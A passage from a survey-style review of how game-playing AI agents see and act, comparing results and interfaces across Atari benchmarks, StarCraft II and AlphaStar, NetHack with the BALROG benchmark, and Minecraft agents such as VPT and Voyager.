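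Baghel and Chopra's *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) comes much closer to isolating the effect of seeing. They kept the model, the joystick and the paused clock the same and changed only what the model received. In one condition, it got only the frame. In another, it first wrote its own list of objects with coordinates, then used that list with the frame. In the other two, it got an exact list from the console's memory, with or without the frame. The table gives the average score over 600 frames. Higher is better, including for the negative scores in *Pong*.

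| Model and game | Frame only | Frame and own list | Frame and exact list | Exact list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, *Pong* | −16 | −3 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, *Breakout* | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, *Space Invaders* | 80 | 150 | 175 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Pong* | −7 | −3 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Breakout* | 7 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Space Invaders* | 95 | 80 | 170 | 95 |
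| GPT-4o, *Pong* | −5 | −6.5 | −3 | −14 |
| GPT-4o, *Breakout* | 7.5 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, *Space Invaders* | 130 | 65 | 185 | 105 |

Adding the exact list to the frame helped every model in every game. Claude's own list helped it almost as much, even though everything in that list was already in the frame. Claude could find the ball and the paddle when asked for them, but it did not use their positions when asked directly for a move. Part of the apparent poor vision was therefore a failure to use what the model could see. Having Claude make its own list required a second query for every frame.

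Gemini and GPT-4o wrote much less accurate lists than Claude. On a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, Claude scored 0.715, Gemini 0.189 and GPT-4o 0.124. In *Space Invaders*, GPT-4o scored half as much with its own mostly wrong list as with the frame alone.

Baghel and Chopra conclude from the last column that models need the frame even when they have exact coordinates. Problems with the prompts could also explain this result. The prompt for playing *Breakout* without the frame tells the model to account for the ball's velocity, but the list gives only its position. This prompt also uses a different coordinate scale from the prompts that include the frame. The conclusion probably does not hold for language models in general, since o3-mini made progress in *Frogger* without any frames.

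Each figure in the table comes from only two runs, and those for *Space Invaders* are the least reliable. In a separate test with ten runs per setting, Baghel and Chopra added random errors to the exact coordinates. Claude's scores fell in *Pong* and *Breakout*, but in *Space Invaders* its score rose from 53 with correct coordinates to 88 with errors averaging about a quarter of the screen. The aliens stand so close together that even random shots often hit one.

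### AtariBench

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer VLMs on 20 fast Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment. Each model plays every game ten times for 30 seconds, and the game restarts at once if the model loses all its lives early. The fixed length matters because surviving longer gives a model more chances to score in some games. Under the original rules, adding one sentence telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to avoid being hit raised its average score in *Phoenix* from 177.9 to 195.4.

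The interface comes close to direct control. A model receives the current frame, a description of the rules and controls, its three most recent turns, and the last three turns in which its score changed or it lost a life. It responds with brief reasoning and one to ten joystick actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The only extra perceptual help is a short text notice when the model gains or loses points or loses a life. The game pauses while the model generates its response, and sticky actions are off.

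Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the VLMs, and random play ranked near the bottom. Fu and colleagues also ran policies that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, each on a single game. Such policies were publicly available for 16 of the 20 games, and they ranked first on 14 of those 16.

A policy could do well in a deterministic game partly by memorising moves, but DQN's scores fell little when Machado and colleagues added sticky actions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The trained policies play these games much better than current VLMs do, but the VLMs had no training on the games, so the gap is not evidence that VLMs learn more slowly.

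AtariBench also illustrates why pixel input is weak evidence that an interface resembles a person's. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 27,938 queries in 200 runs, about 140 per run, and wrote roughly 700 tokens (words or parts of words) per query. Each query covered about a fifth of a second of play. A person has to see, decide and move within that time, while the model has no time limit for thinking.

Even the length of a run is uncertain. Fu and colleagues count 30 frames per second, so a 30-second run has 900 frames, and they repeat each action for three frames. Bellemare and colleagues give the console's normal speed as 60 frames per second. If each of the 900 frames is a single console frame, the run covers 15 seconds of play at normal speed.

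#### Asking the models what they see

To find out why the models fail, Fu and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about frames from ten of the games. Perception questions ask about a single image, for example how many yellow fish are in the water or whether the fishing line is left of a certain fish. Motion questions show a sequence of frames and ask which way something is moving. Decision questions ask for the best next move. Each model answered every question five times. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers. It also includes GPT-5.6-Sol, which Fu and colleagues used as a judge rather than a player.

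| Model and reasoning effort | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 88 | 51 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100 | 69 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91 | 74 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 91 | 73 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low | 61 | 65 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65 | 72 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 88 | 93 | 98 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes about still images but was wrong about movement in roughly a third of cases. A detector that labels the objects in one frame would help it little, but a list of directions and speeds might help a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with still images too. These differences are rough because there are only 20 perception questions, 20 motion questions and ten decision questions, with each decision question in a short and a long version.

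The decision questions also test perception, because a model must see where the fishing line and the fish are before it can say which way the line should move. A test that stated both positions in words would better isolate decision-making.

GPT-5.6-Sol scored 93% on motion, well above the 74% achieved by the best of the models that played. Newer models may therefore have overcome much of the weakness that AtariBench identifies, although answering questions about movement is easier than acting on it many times in a row.

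GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as the judge, examined 300 randomly chosen turns by three models and found errors in 106. It attributed 41 to misjudging motion or mispredicting where an object was heading, 27 to decisions and control, 19 to misjudging the relative positions of objects, and 15 to other visual mistakes. In another sample of 100 failed turns by GPT-5.4, 66 began with a misunderstanding of the current situation, and 46 of those led to a bad action. Another 15 were planning errors made after the model had understood the situation. These figures are estimates because the judge relied partly on the models' written reasoning.

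Some of the visual mistakes came from the history in the model's prompt. In *Freeway*, GPT-5.4 described a car as being to the right of the chicken the model was guiding across the road, when the car had already passed to the left. Earlier frames in the same prompt showed the car on the right. Fu and colleagues queried the models again on 28 cases with position errors. The models repeated an error of this kind in 11 cases when given the full history and in three when given only the current frame. Models need earlier frames to judge motion, but those frames can also lead them to report an object's old position as its current one.

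Changing the text notices or the length of action sequences mostly had small effects. Removing the notices lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in *Breakout* from 2.3 to 1.5, because it sometimes failed to serve another ball after losing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well without them. When Gemini 3 Flash had to choose one action at a time, its *Breakout* score rose from 3.7 to 4.6, but seven other comparisons of this kind showed no significant difference.

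### Three ways into StarCraft II

In *StarCraft II*, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player can command hundreds of units in real time. The screen shows only part of the map, so players have to keep moving the camera. Enemy units stay hidden unless a friendly unit is close enough to see them.

In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues released an environment that lets programs play the game. Programs can now connect to it through three interfaces, which *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) also distinguishes.

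| Interface | What the agent receives | What it no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered pixels | Colour images of the battlefield and the small overview map | Read the menus and panels, which the images leave out |
| Feature layers | One grid per property, such as unit type, health or owner | Recognise units by their appearance |
| Raw units | A list of units with their exact attributes | Recognise units, or select them by clicking |

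The 2017 release supplied feature layers instead of colour images. These layers look like pictures but contain labels. In the unit-type layer, for example, a pixel's value identifies the type of unit at that spot. The layers also show the battlefield from directly above, so a unit stays the same size wherever it stands, whereas players see the battlefield in perspective. Vinyals and colleagues played the game through the layers to check that this view did not put agents at a serious disadvantage.

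An agent's actions also differ from a human player's. To queue a move order, a person presses M, holds Shift and clicks on a destination. An agent sends all this as one command with coordinates. There are about 300 such commands, and the environment lists which are currently legal. These are named actions in the sense used in earlier sections, although the agent must still pick the exact point. Vinyals and colleagues let their agents act on every eighth step of the game, or about 180 times a minute. The agents reached the level of a novice in small practice games but made no significant progress in full matches.

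### AlphaStar and the camera

In December 2018, AlphaStar became the first AI to beat professional *StarCraft II* players, winning all ten of its matches against TLO and MaNa. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the program the following month.

In those matches AlphaStar used the raw interface. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the ten agents could effectively see the entire map at once, as if fully zoomed out. Enemy units out of sight of AlphaStar's own units remained hidden, but AlphaStar did not have to choose which battle to look at, as human players constantly must.

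DeepMind then tried a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it. One loss is weak evidence that the camera made the difference, because even an agent that wins 90% of its games loses some, and MaNa by then knew more about how AlphaStar played. DeepMind still estimated that the new agent was very strong.

Speed was the more contentious issue. Packt Hub reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents, and reacted after about 350 milliseconds. Critics replied that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks the critics are mostly right but that the comparison is harder than it looks.

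An agent's average action rate can be much lower than its rate during a fight. An agent that makes 200 actions per minute for 50 seconds and 680 per minute for the next ten averages 280, but if those ten seconds decide a battle, it fought that battle at a rate above the 500 that professionals often reach at their peaks. The average also doesn't measure precision. Human players misclick and repeat orders, while a program that uses the raw interface can specify a unit directly.

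Packt's *Google DeepMind's AI AlphaStar beats StarCraft II pros TLO and MaNa* drew the opposite conclusion. Because AlphaStar switched its attention between places about 30 times a minute, much like its opponents, the article inferred that it won through better decisions rather than faster clicks or the raw interface. This does not follow, because the switching rate does not show how precisely an agent controls units after each switch. Superior control also does not rule out good strategy. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz added that AlphaStar sometimes used strategies its opponents had never met, so it may have surprised them rather than out-thought them.

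DeepMind changed the interface in response to at least part of this criticism. In October 2019, DeepMind (2019) presented a version that had stricter limits on its actions and viewed the game through a camera, which it had to use actions to move. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* adds that the agent's peak action rates were substantially lower than those of humans. The agent played on the public European servers and reached Grandmaster, the top league. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, this put it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players.

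This is much better evidence of strategic skill than the first ten matches, because an agent that must choose where to look and acts no faster than its opponents at their fastest cannot win by seeing the whole map or by sheer speed. Canaan et al. (2019) doubt that any such adjustment can make the contest fair. They argue that AI systems vary too widely for any game to compare them fairly with people, and that only something physically, mentally and socially close to a human could meaningfully be called "human-level".

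However, the camera restricted only where AlphaStar could look. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) explains that the later version still used the raw interface, but received unit data only for the area within the camera's view. AlphaStar therefore reached the top league without having to recognise a tank in an image or read a number on the screen. Its rank is evidence about its decisions and control, but it is unknown how well the same agent would have played from the rendered pixels.

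### Language models in StarCraft II

Language models are usually too slow for a game that advances 22 steps a second. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games for language models, solves this by pausing *StarCraft II* while the model chooses its next action. The agents work from text and play full matches against the game's built-in computer opponent and against each other. Pausing removes the need for speed, the main issue in the dispute over AlphaStar, so success in *Orak* is evidence of planning but not of real-time play. The ratings from matches between models come from a single experiment, so small differences in rating are unreliable.

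Most vision-language agents play small battles instead, in which two groups of units fight without bases or resources. The agent in *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) receives a screenshot, a written description of that screenshot and tactical advice from a web search. Its prompt also includes information from the overview map, which can show enemies beyond the unit's own sight. A model could therefore get most of the information it needs without using the screenshot.

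The newest agent of this kind is *JEV-Star* (2026), which combines a fast controller with GPT-6 as a planner. It has ten recorded wins on six battle maps, seven with GPT-6 and three with the controller alone. The planner did not always help. On one map, the controller won twice by itself and only once with GPT-6. The recordings show the fighting and the surviving units but not the planner's input, so they are not evidence that GPT-6 can play from pixels.

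*AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents AVACraft, a benchmark with 21 scenarios that supplies colour images, written descriptions and structured data about the units. VLMs such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL won 75–90% of battles without any training on the game, while agents trained with reinforcement learning peaked at 19.3% after five million steps.

In AtariBench, by contrast, trained policies beat the VLMs almost everywhere. The two results are compatible, because five million steps is a modest amount of training for agents that learn the game from nothing, while a VLM that receives a written description already knows what the units are. It is also unclear from the win rates whether the VLMs used the images, since the text and the structured data contain much of the same information. AVACraft could be used to test this by having the same model play the same battles with the images alone,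 with the text alone and with both.

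## NetHack and BALROG

NetHack's normal display is text, so an agent can receive nearly what a player sees without OCR or a detector. The 1987 dungeon game runs in a terminal, a window that shows only characters. For example, *d* can be a small dog, *f* can be a kitten, and > marks stairs leading down. In Atari games or *StarCraft II*, by contrast, a symbolic description replaces the picture with information in a form players never see.

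In NetHack, the player has to descend more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and escape with it. The game generates new levels each time, and a player whose character dies has to start over. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of turns, but the game waits for each key press, so responding slowly doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage.

### The NetHack Learning Environment

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connected the unmodified game to software agents. The table lists what an agent can observe. Its last row comes from the version described in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022).

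| Observation | Content | What a player sees |
|---|---|---|
| Glyph numbers | A 21 × 79 grid in which each number identifies a type of monster, object or terrain | A character, which can be ambiguous |
| Characters and colours | The same grid as the terminal draws it | The same |
| Status line | 25 numbers, including health, hunger, gold and position | Mostly the same |
| Message | The game's latest message | The same |
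| Inventory | Up to 55 items with their letters and descriptions | The same, after pressing *i* |
| Terminal output | All characters and colours on the screen, and the cursor position | Exactly this |

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, call the full set of observations far richer than a human player's view. But much of the difference is convenience. A player can press a semicolon to look up what a symbol on the map stands for, while an agent with the glyph numbers can identify the symbol without this step. The glyph grid covers only what the game currently displays, so it does not reveal a monster in a room the player cannot see.

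The agent acts through single key presses. Küttler and colleagues count 93 of them, 16 for movement and 77 for commands such as eating, kicking and praying, and later descriptions list up to 121. What a key does depends on the situation. To throw a dagger, a player presses *t*, then the dagger's inventory letter, then a direction. Eight of the movement keys make the character run until something gets in the way. This is a primitive action available to every NetHack player, though in most games it would require a macro.

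Küttler and colleagues ask researchers to report which actions they allowed and which sequences they hard-coded. They also forbid agents from reloading saved positions during testing, which rules out the kind of search that did very well on Atari games.

The full game is too complex for testing one ability at a time, so *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool for making small levels out of NetHack's monsters, objects and terrain. In one level, the agent must find a wand in a labyrinth, kill a minotaur with it, and eat an apple. Researchers can restrict the keys to those a task needs. MiniHack also adds two kinds of observation, a picture of the map and a written label for each square, such as "killer bee" or "closed door". Researchers can therefore present the same level as symbols, pixels or words without changing the actions.

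### Hand-written bots against learned agents

The 2021 NetHack Challenge compared handwritten programs with agents trained by machine learning. All entrants had the same observations and 113 keys, and the type of character they had to play kept changing. In the final phase, Hambro and colleagues evaluated submissions over 4,096 games and ranked them by wins, then by median score. No agent won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

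Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Even that entry, RAPH, used a trained network only for fighting and fixed rules for exploration, eating and equipment. Piterbarg and colleagues report that the bots' median score was more than four times that of neural agents.

AutoAscend keeps a record of the dungeon and switches between strategies. It stops exploring when it notices a monster, and stops fighting when it needs emergency healing. In combat, it scores 34 possible actions and takes the best one. It eats fresh, safe corpses until full, eats stored rations when hungry, and prays when fainting from hunger, but at most once every 500 turns.

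The bots and the neural agents used the same game interface, but AutoAscend added its own layer of named actions and macros. Its lead therefore reflects a combination of scripted skills, careful record-keeping and expert knowledge. Some neural teams also changed the actions. Kakao Brain, for example, separated the type of action from its direction and the item used, so that a key no longer had several meanings.

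Piterbarg and colleagues came closer to measuring how much dividing decisions into skills helps. They recorded more than 100,000 AutoAscend games, noting which of the bot's 11 strategies had produced each key press, and trained neural networks to imitate it. Networks that also learned to predict the strategy had a 40% higher mean score and a 50% higher median than networks that learned only the key presses. Enlarging the networks that learned only the key presses did not produce the same gain. Both kinds had the same observations and keys, so the improvement came from organising decisions into skills. Even the best network scored far below AutoAscend.

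These scores are a poor measure of progress in the game, so AutoAscend's threefold lead does not mean that it got three times as far. Hambro and colleagues describe 5,300 as just above a beginner's score, while games that people win average 6.98 million. Some entrants also protected their median scores by keeping weak characters on the upper levels or ending games early.

### BALROG's two tracks

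*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on NetHack, MiniHack and four other games. It is the main comparison of text with images across several games. Every score runs from 0 to 100.

| Game | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow instructions in a simple grid, such as fetching a key | 0 or 100 |
| Crafter | Gather resources, make tools and survive in a two-dimensional game like Minecraft | Share of 22 milestones |
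| TextWorld | Explore, find objects and cook in a text adventure | Share of the maximum score |
| Baba Is AI | Solve puzzles by pushing words to change the rules | 0 or 100 |
| MiniHack | Get through mazes, fights, box-pushing puzzles and short quests | 0 or 100 |
| NetHack | Get as far as possible in the full game | Estimated chance of winning |

The NetHack score is the chance, based on records of human games, that a person who got as far as the agent would go on to win. It uses either the dungeon level or the character's experience level, whichever gives the higher chance.

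In the language-only track, the model reads a description such as "a blue box 3 steps right". In MiniHack and NetHack, it also gets the map as characters. No track provides images alone. The vision-language track adds a picture of the current state to the description, while the record of earlier steps remains text. In NetHack, however, the picture replaces the character map.

Both tracks are tool-assisted because the model answers with named actions such as "north" or "eat". If the answer is invalid, BALROG notifies the model and executes a default action, such as doing nothing. An invalid command therefore wastes one turn, whereas an agent in StarBench loses the whole fight after ten in a row.

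The text description of the NetHack game state contains more than a transcript of the screen. According to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023), the program that writes the description requires the environment's full observations. The program can therefore name a monster that the terminal shows only as a letter.

### The effect of adding images

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that models do much worse when they also receive an image. Their overall averages are a flawed basis for this comparison, because the language-only average includes a sixth game, TextWorld, which has no images. The table below therefore averages the published scores for the five games in both tracks.

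| Model | Text only | Text and image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8 | 35.5 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2 | 25.8 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 22.6 | −8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5 | 21.0 | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4 | 15.4 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6 | 14.9 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9 | 8.4 | −10.4 |

The correction matters most for the Gemini models. Google's service wrongly blocked many TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so both models received a zero for that game. On the same five games, adding images barely changes Gemini 1.5 Pro's score and lowers Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 2.6 points. In the published averages, Pro appears to gain almost five points from images and Flash appears to gain slightly.

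Five of the seven models did worse with images, but only the drops for GPT-4o and the two Llama models are clearly larger than chance variation. Those three drops are at least four times their standard errors, a measure of how much a result varies by chance. The other changes, including Claude's gain, are less than twice their standard errors.

GPT-4o's score fell most in the simplest settings, from 77.6 to 62.0 in BabyAI and from 33.7 to 18.6 in Baba Is AI. Claude improved from 68 to 82 in BabyAI but dropped slightly in Baba Is AI. Its MiniHack score rose from 15 to 22.5, or from six successes to nine if there were 40 runs, as the size of the reported error suggests.

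NetHack adds almost nothing to the comparison because each model played only five games per track and none scored above 1.2 with images. The best text-only score was 1.57, by the reasoning model o1-preview, which Paglieri and colleagues tested only on NetHack and only with text.

Poor decisions explain much of this failure. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked. Models also tended to leave the dungeon by the first staircase, even though some of them could explain that this ends the game at once. Better vision would not fix either mistake. AutoAscend avoids eating rotten food with a short rule about which corpses are safe.

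All of these scores are now out of date, since the models are from 2024, but BALROG itself is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an exercise in which readers build an agent that reflects on its own play and test it on these games. Paglieri and colleagues' leaderboard accepts new prompting strategies for existing models as well as new models, so a higher entry may reflect a better harness rather than a better model. The track a score comes from also matters. The research group Epoch AI takes its BALROG results from the official leaderboard, and its methodology page, *BALROG*, describes the observations as text, so these results are not evidence about vision.

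### Why an added image could hurt

Weak vision only partly explains the lower scores. Outside NetHack, and possibly MiniHack, the model still had the whole description from the language-only track. A model that could not read the picture could have ignored it and scored the same. The picture must therefore have lowered the score by changing how the model used the text. For example, the model might have misjudged an object's position in the picture and trusted that over the correct position in the description.

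Paglieri and colleagues tested whether the drawing style was the problem, since few training images look like Crafter's flat tiles, by redrawing the game with Minecraft's three-dimensional models, which should be more familiar. Six of the seven models then scored lower, including Claude, which fell from 37.3 to 25.5. This is evidence against the idea that more familiar images are enough to fix the problem. However, distances on a grid may be harder to judge in a three-dimensional view, which could have cancelled out any benefit. The Llama scores are also inconsistent, since Llama 3.2 11B scores 23.6 with the flat tiles in this test but 15.9 in the main results for Crafter with images.

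Alternatively, the image and text may compete for the model's attention. If so, even an image that the model reads correctly could distract it from more useful text. Paglieri and colleagues suggest something similar, attributing the decline to confusion from the added visual input. They also suggest that Claude did better partly because its developers had trained it to operate computers, which requires using images and text together. The results are consistent with this, but BALROG does not test it.

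The image also makes the input longer, and models may use long inputs less well. BALROG limits this effect by including only one image at a time, but cannot rule it out because no condition adds the same amount of irrelevant material.

If the text already describes everything that matters, the image adds no useful information. This would explain why a model fails to improve with images, but not why it gets worse. The text is also incomplete in some games. The description for Baba Is AI leaves out the edges of the grid, and an example from Crafter lists only one square of grass, one tree and one cow. A model that reads images well could therefore benefit from them, as Claude may have done in Crafter.

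BALROG's design can show that adding an image changes a model's score, and that complete text alone cannot explain a drop. Misreading the image, competition for attention and longer input cannot be separated as causes of the drop, because adding the image introduces all three possibilities at once. In NetHack, losing the character map is another possible cause.

Baghel and Chopra's Atari experiment included the image-only condition that BALROG lacks. GPT-4o did better with the frame and the exact object list than with the list alone, the opposite of the BALROG result. Besides the problems with the Atari prompts, the form of the text may explain part of the difference. BALROG often gives directions relative to the player, such as "3 steps right", which a model can turn into a move almost immediately. The Atari list gave screen coordinates instead. Adding an image may therefore help when the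 text is hard to use but hurt performance when it is easy to use.

Two more conditions would separate most of the explanations for the loss. The first would add a blank image of the same size to the text. If scores fell as much as with the real picture, longer input or the presence of an image would be enough to explain the loss. The second would add a picture from a different moment in the game. A model that did much worse with this picture than with the blank one would be relying on the image even when it contradicts the text. An image-only run would also measure how well the model can play from the picture alone, which neither of BALROG's tracks does.

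## MineDojo, VPT and Voyager in Minecraft

Minecraft is a first-person game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and turn them into tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamonds. BALROG varied what a model sees but kept its named actions the same. MineDojo, VPT and Voyager, three Minecraft projects from 2022 and 2023, differ in both what the agent sees and how it acts, so even making a wooden pickaxe is a different task in each.

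*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang et al., 2022) released a research version of Minecraft with more than 3,000 tasks and trained an agent on 12 of them. *Video PreTraining* (VPT; Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022), from OpenAI, trained an agent to imitate videos of human players. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) had GPT-4 write programs that control the character. None of these agents is a VLM, because the first two take images but output actions instead of text, and the version of GPT-4 available for *Voyager* could not take images.

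### One pickaxe, three interfaces

A player makes a wooden pickaxe by combining three planks and two sticks at a crafting table. Making the table takes four planks and making a batch of four sticks takes two, so the player needs nine planks in total. Each log yields four planks, so three logs are enough. The comparison below lists what an agent must produce at each stage, with Voyager's commands slightly shortened.

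| Stage | MineDojo | VPT | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get three logs | Walk to a tree, face the trunk and attack it until each log comes loose | The same, with keys and mouse, holding the left button for about 60 actions per log | mineBlock("oak_log", 3) |
| Make 12 planks | "Craft" with the number of the plank recipe, three times | Press E, drag the logs into the crafting grid and take out the planks | craftItem("oak_planks", 3) |
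| Make a crafting table | "Craft" with the table's recipe number | Put one plank in each of the four squares and take out the table | craftItem("crafting_table", 1) |
| Make four sticks | "Craft" with the stick recipe number | Put one plank above another and take out the sticks | craftItem("stick", 1) |
| Set up the table | "Place" with the table's inventory slot | Close the window, select the table, aim at the ground and right-click | placeItem("crafting_table", position) |
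| Make the pickaxe | "Craft" with the pickaxe's recipe number | Right-click the table, lay out three planks and two sticks in the right pattern and take out the pickaxe | craftItem("wooden_pickaxe", 1) |

In MineDojo, gathering wood resembles ordinary play because the agent has to find a tree and aim at it. Once it has the logs, the agent makes the pickaxe with seven named actions, without opening a window or dragging an item. Along with the image, MineDojo can report the agent's inventory, health and position, the contents of a 3 × 3 × 3 cube of blocks around it, and whether a crafting table is nearby.

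VPT comes close to direct control. Its agent receives only the game's image, shrunk from 640 × 360 to 128 × 128 pixels, and chooses keys and a mouse movement 20 times per second of game time. According to Baker and colleagues, proficient players need a median of 970 such actions to obtain a crafting table and 1,390 to make a wooden tool. The last three stages therefore take a person roughly 420 actions, but only three in MineDojo. The game can run slower than real time, so the agent can take longer than a second to compute 20 actions.

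In Voyager, GPT-4 can produce all six stages as a single program. It receives a text observation listing the character's inventory, health and position, and the names of blocks and creatures within 32 blocks. The functions it calls are macros. For example, craftItem moves the character to the crafting table and looks up the recipe, and mineBlock finds the blocks, moves the character to them, digs them out and collects them. The code for mineBlock selects blocks by name and distance without checking whether the character can see them, so it can use hidden state, such as the location of iron ore inside solid rock.

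Zhang and colleagues list MineDojo and Voyager in one row of their comparison of game benchmarks, as settings that supply pixels and text. This is correct for MineDojo but not for Voyager. Wang and colleagues built Voyager's environment on MineDojo, which may explain the error, but their agent used neither MineDojo's images nor its "craft" action.

### MineRL's two interfaces

MineDojo and VPT both build on *MineRL*, an earlier platform for which Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) released more than 60 million recorded steps of human play, or about 830 hours at 20 steps per second. Each step contains an image, data such as the inventory and the distance to the objective, key presses, mouse movements, and combined actions such as crafting an item (*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, 2019).

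MineDojo kept crafting as a single action. Baker and colleagues had their agent craft with the mouse instead, and restored the health display and the bar of carried items, which MineRL had removed from the image. Fan and colleagues list this environment as MineRL version 1.0, separately from version 0.4. A result "in MineRL" can therefore come from either interface, depending on the version.

### What each agent achieved

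MineDojo's own agent could not craft items such as pickaxes. Fan and colleagues limited it to 89 actions for moving, looking around, attacking and using an item, and they gave it the equipment for each task, such as a diamond sword for fights. To train it, they first built MineCLIP, a model that rates how well a video clip matches a written goal. They trained MineCLIP on 640,000 short YouTube clips paired with the narrators' words. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with MineCLIP's rating as part or all of its reward.

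The MineDojo agent hunted a cow in 83.5% of attempts, beat a zombie in 47.3% and sheared a sheep in 12.1%, but never beat an enderman, one of the game's stronger monsters. Some results varied widely between training runs. The success rate for milking a cow, for example, was 64.5%, plus or minus 37.1 points.

The VPT agent learned from online videos, which show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. To label these videos with actions, Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions, then trained a labelling model on 1,962 hours of the recordings. The model infers an action from the frames before and after it, and it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video for the agent to imitate.

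The resulting agent averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and got no further towards a pickaxe. It began to make wooden and stone tools after extra training on about 420 hours of people building simple houses.

Baker and colleagues trained another version, which went much further, on videos of the opening minutes of games. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The reinforcement learning covered about 14 billion frames, or more than 20 years of play at normal speed. The table gives the share of ten-minute games in which the agent obtained each item, and the share for people with the same goal.

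| Item | VPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent matched or beat people at every step before the last, crafting a diamond pickaxe. People who found diamonds usually went on to craft the pickaxe, while the agent did so in only about one in eight of the games where it found diamonds. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may often have found too few.

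Wang and colleagues trained no model for Voyager and relied on what GPT-4 had learned about Minecraft in training. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program for it and revises the program when it fails. A separate GPT-4 query checks the result, and Voyager saves successful programs in a library for later use. All three runs produced wooden, stone and iron tools, after an average of 6, 11 and 21 rounds of programming respectively. One run also produced a diamond sword, after 102 of the 160 rounds allowed. In a separate test, Voyager started in new worlds with an empty inventory but kept its saved programs. It made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average.

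The wooden pickaxe is a poor test of what GPT-4 knew, because an example in the checker's prompt gives the recipe. When the character lacks an ingredient, the game also returns a message such as "I need: 2 more planks".

Wang and colleagues report that Voyager made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than their Minecraft adaptation of AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into smaller ones. This ratio is doubtful because it is based on AutoGPT making wooden tools in all three runs, while the published list of items from its first run includes no tools. AutoGPT's result for iron tools, 135 ± 103 rounds, is also inconsistent with three successes within 160 rounds, because three numbers no greater than 160 with a mean of 135 have a standard deviation of at most 43. Voyager's item lists are consistent with its tool results.

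### Why the results do not fit on one scale

Voyager crafted a diamond pickaxe in all three of its attempts and VPT did so in 2.5% of its games, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the attempts had different limits. Each VPT game lasted ten minutes. Voyager had up to 50 rounds of programming per attempt, and a round has no fixed length. A single call to its exploration function can last a minute by default, and smelting takes 12 seconds per item.

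The penalty for dying also differed. VPT's agent dropped everything it carried, as players normally do, while Voyager kept its inventory. Most importantly, Voyager's functions did the searching, walking, digging and crafting that made up nearly all of VPT's actions. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that use pixels and low-level controls, because this would not be "an apple-to-apple comparison". MineDojo's agent cannot be included in such a comparison because it could not craft.

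An agent with a more demanding interface can still score higher. Baker and colleagues note that earlier agents with simplified actions found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games. VPT found them in almost 20% of 10-minute games, even though it had to use the mouse for crafting. But VPT had far more training data, so these scores can't be used to estimate the effect of the interface.

### Were the simplifications justified?

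Earlier teams simplified the controls to make exploration easier. Chopping one log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that presses the attack button at random half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of succeeding, or roughly one in a quintillion. When Baker and colleagues trained an agent with reinforcement learning alone, it never learned to collect logs reliably. Simplifying the controls is therefore justified for agents that learn the game from nothing, but VPT's success shows that the case for it is much weaker when agents can first learn from people.

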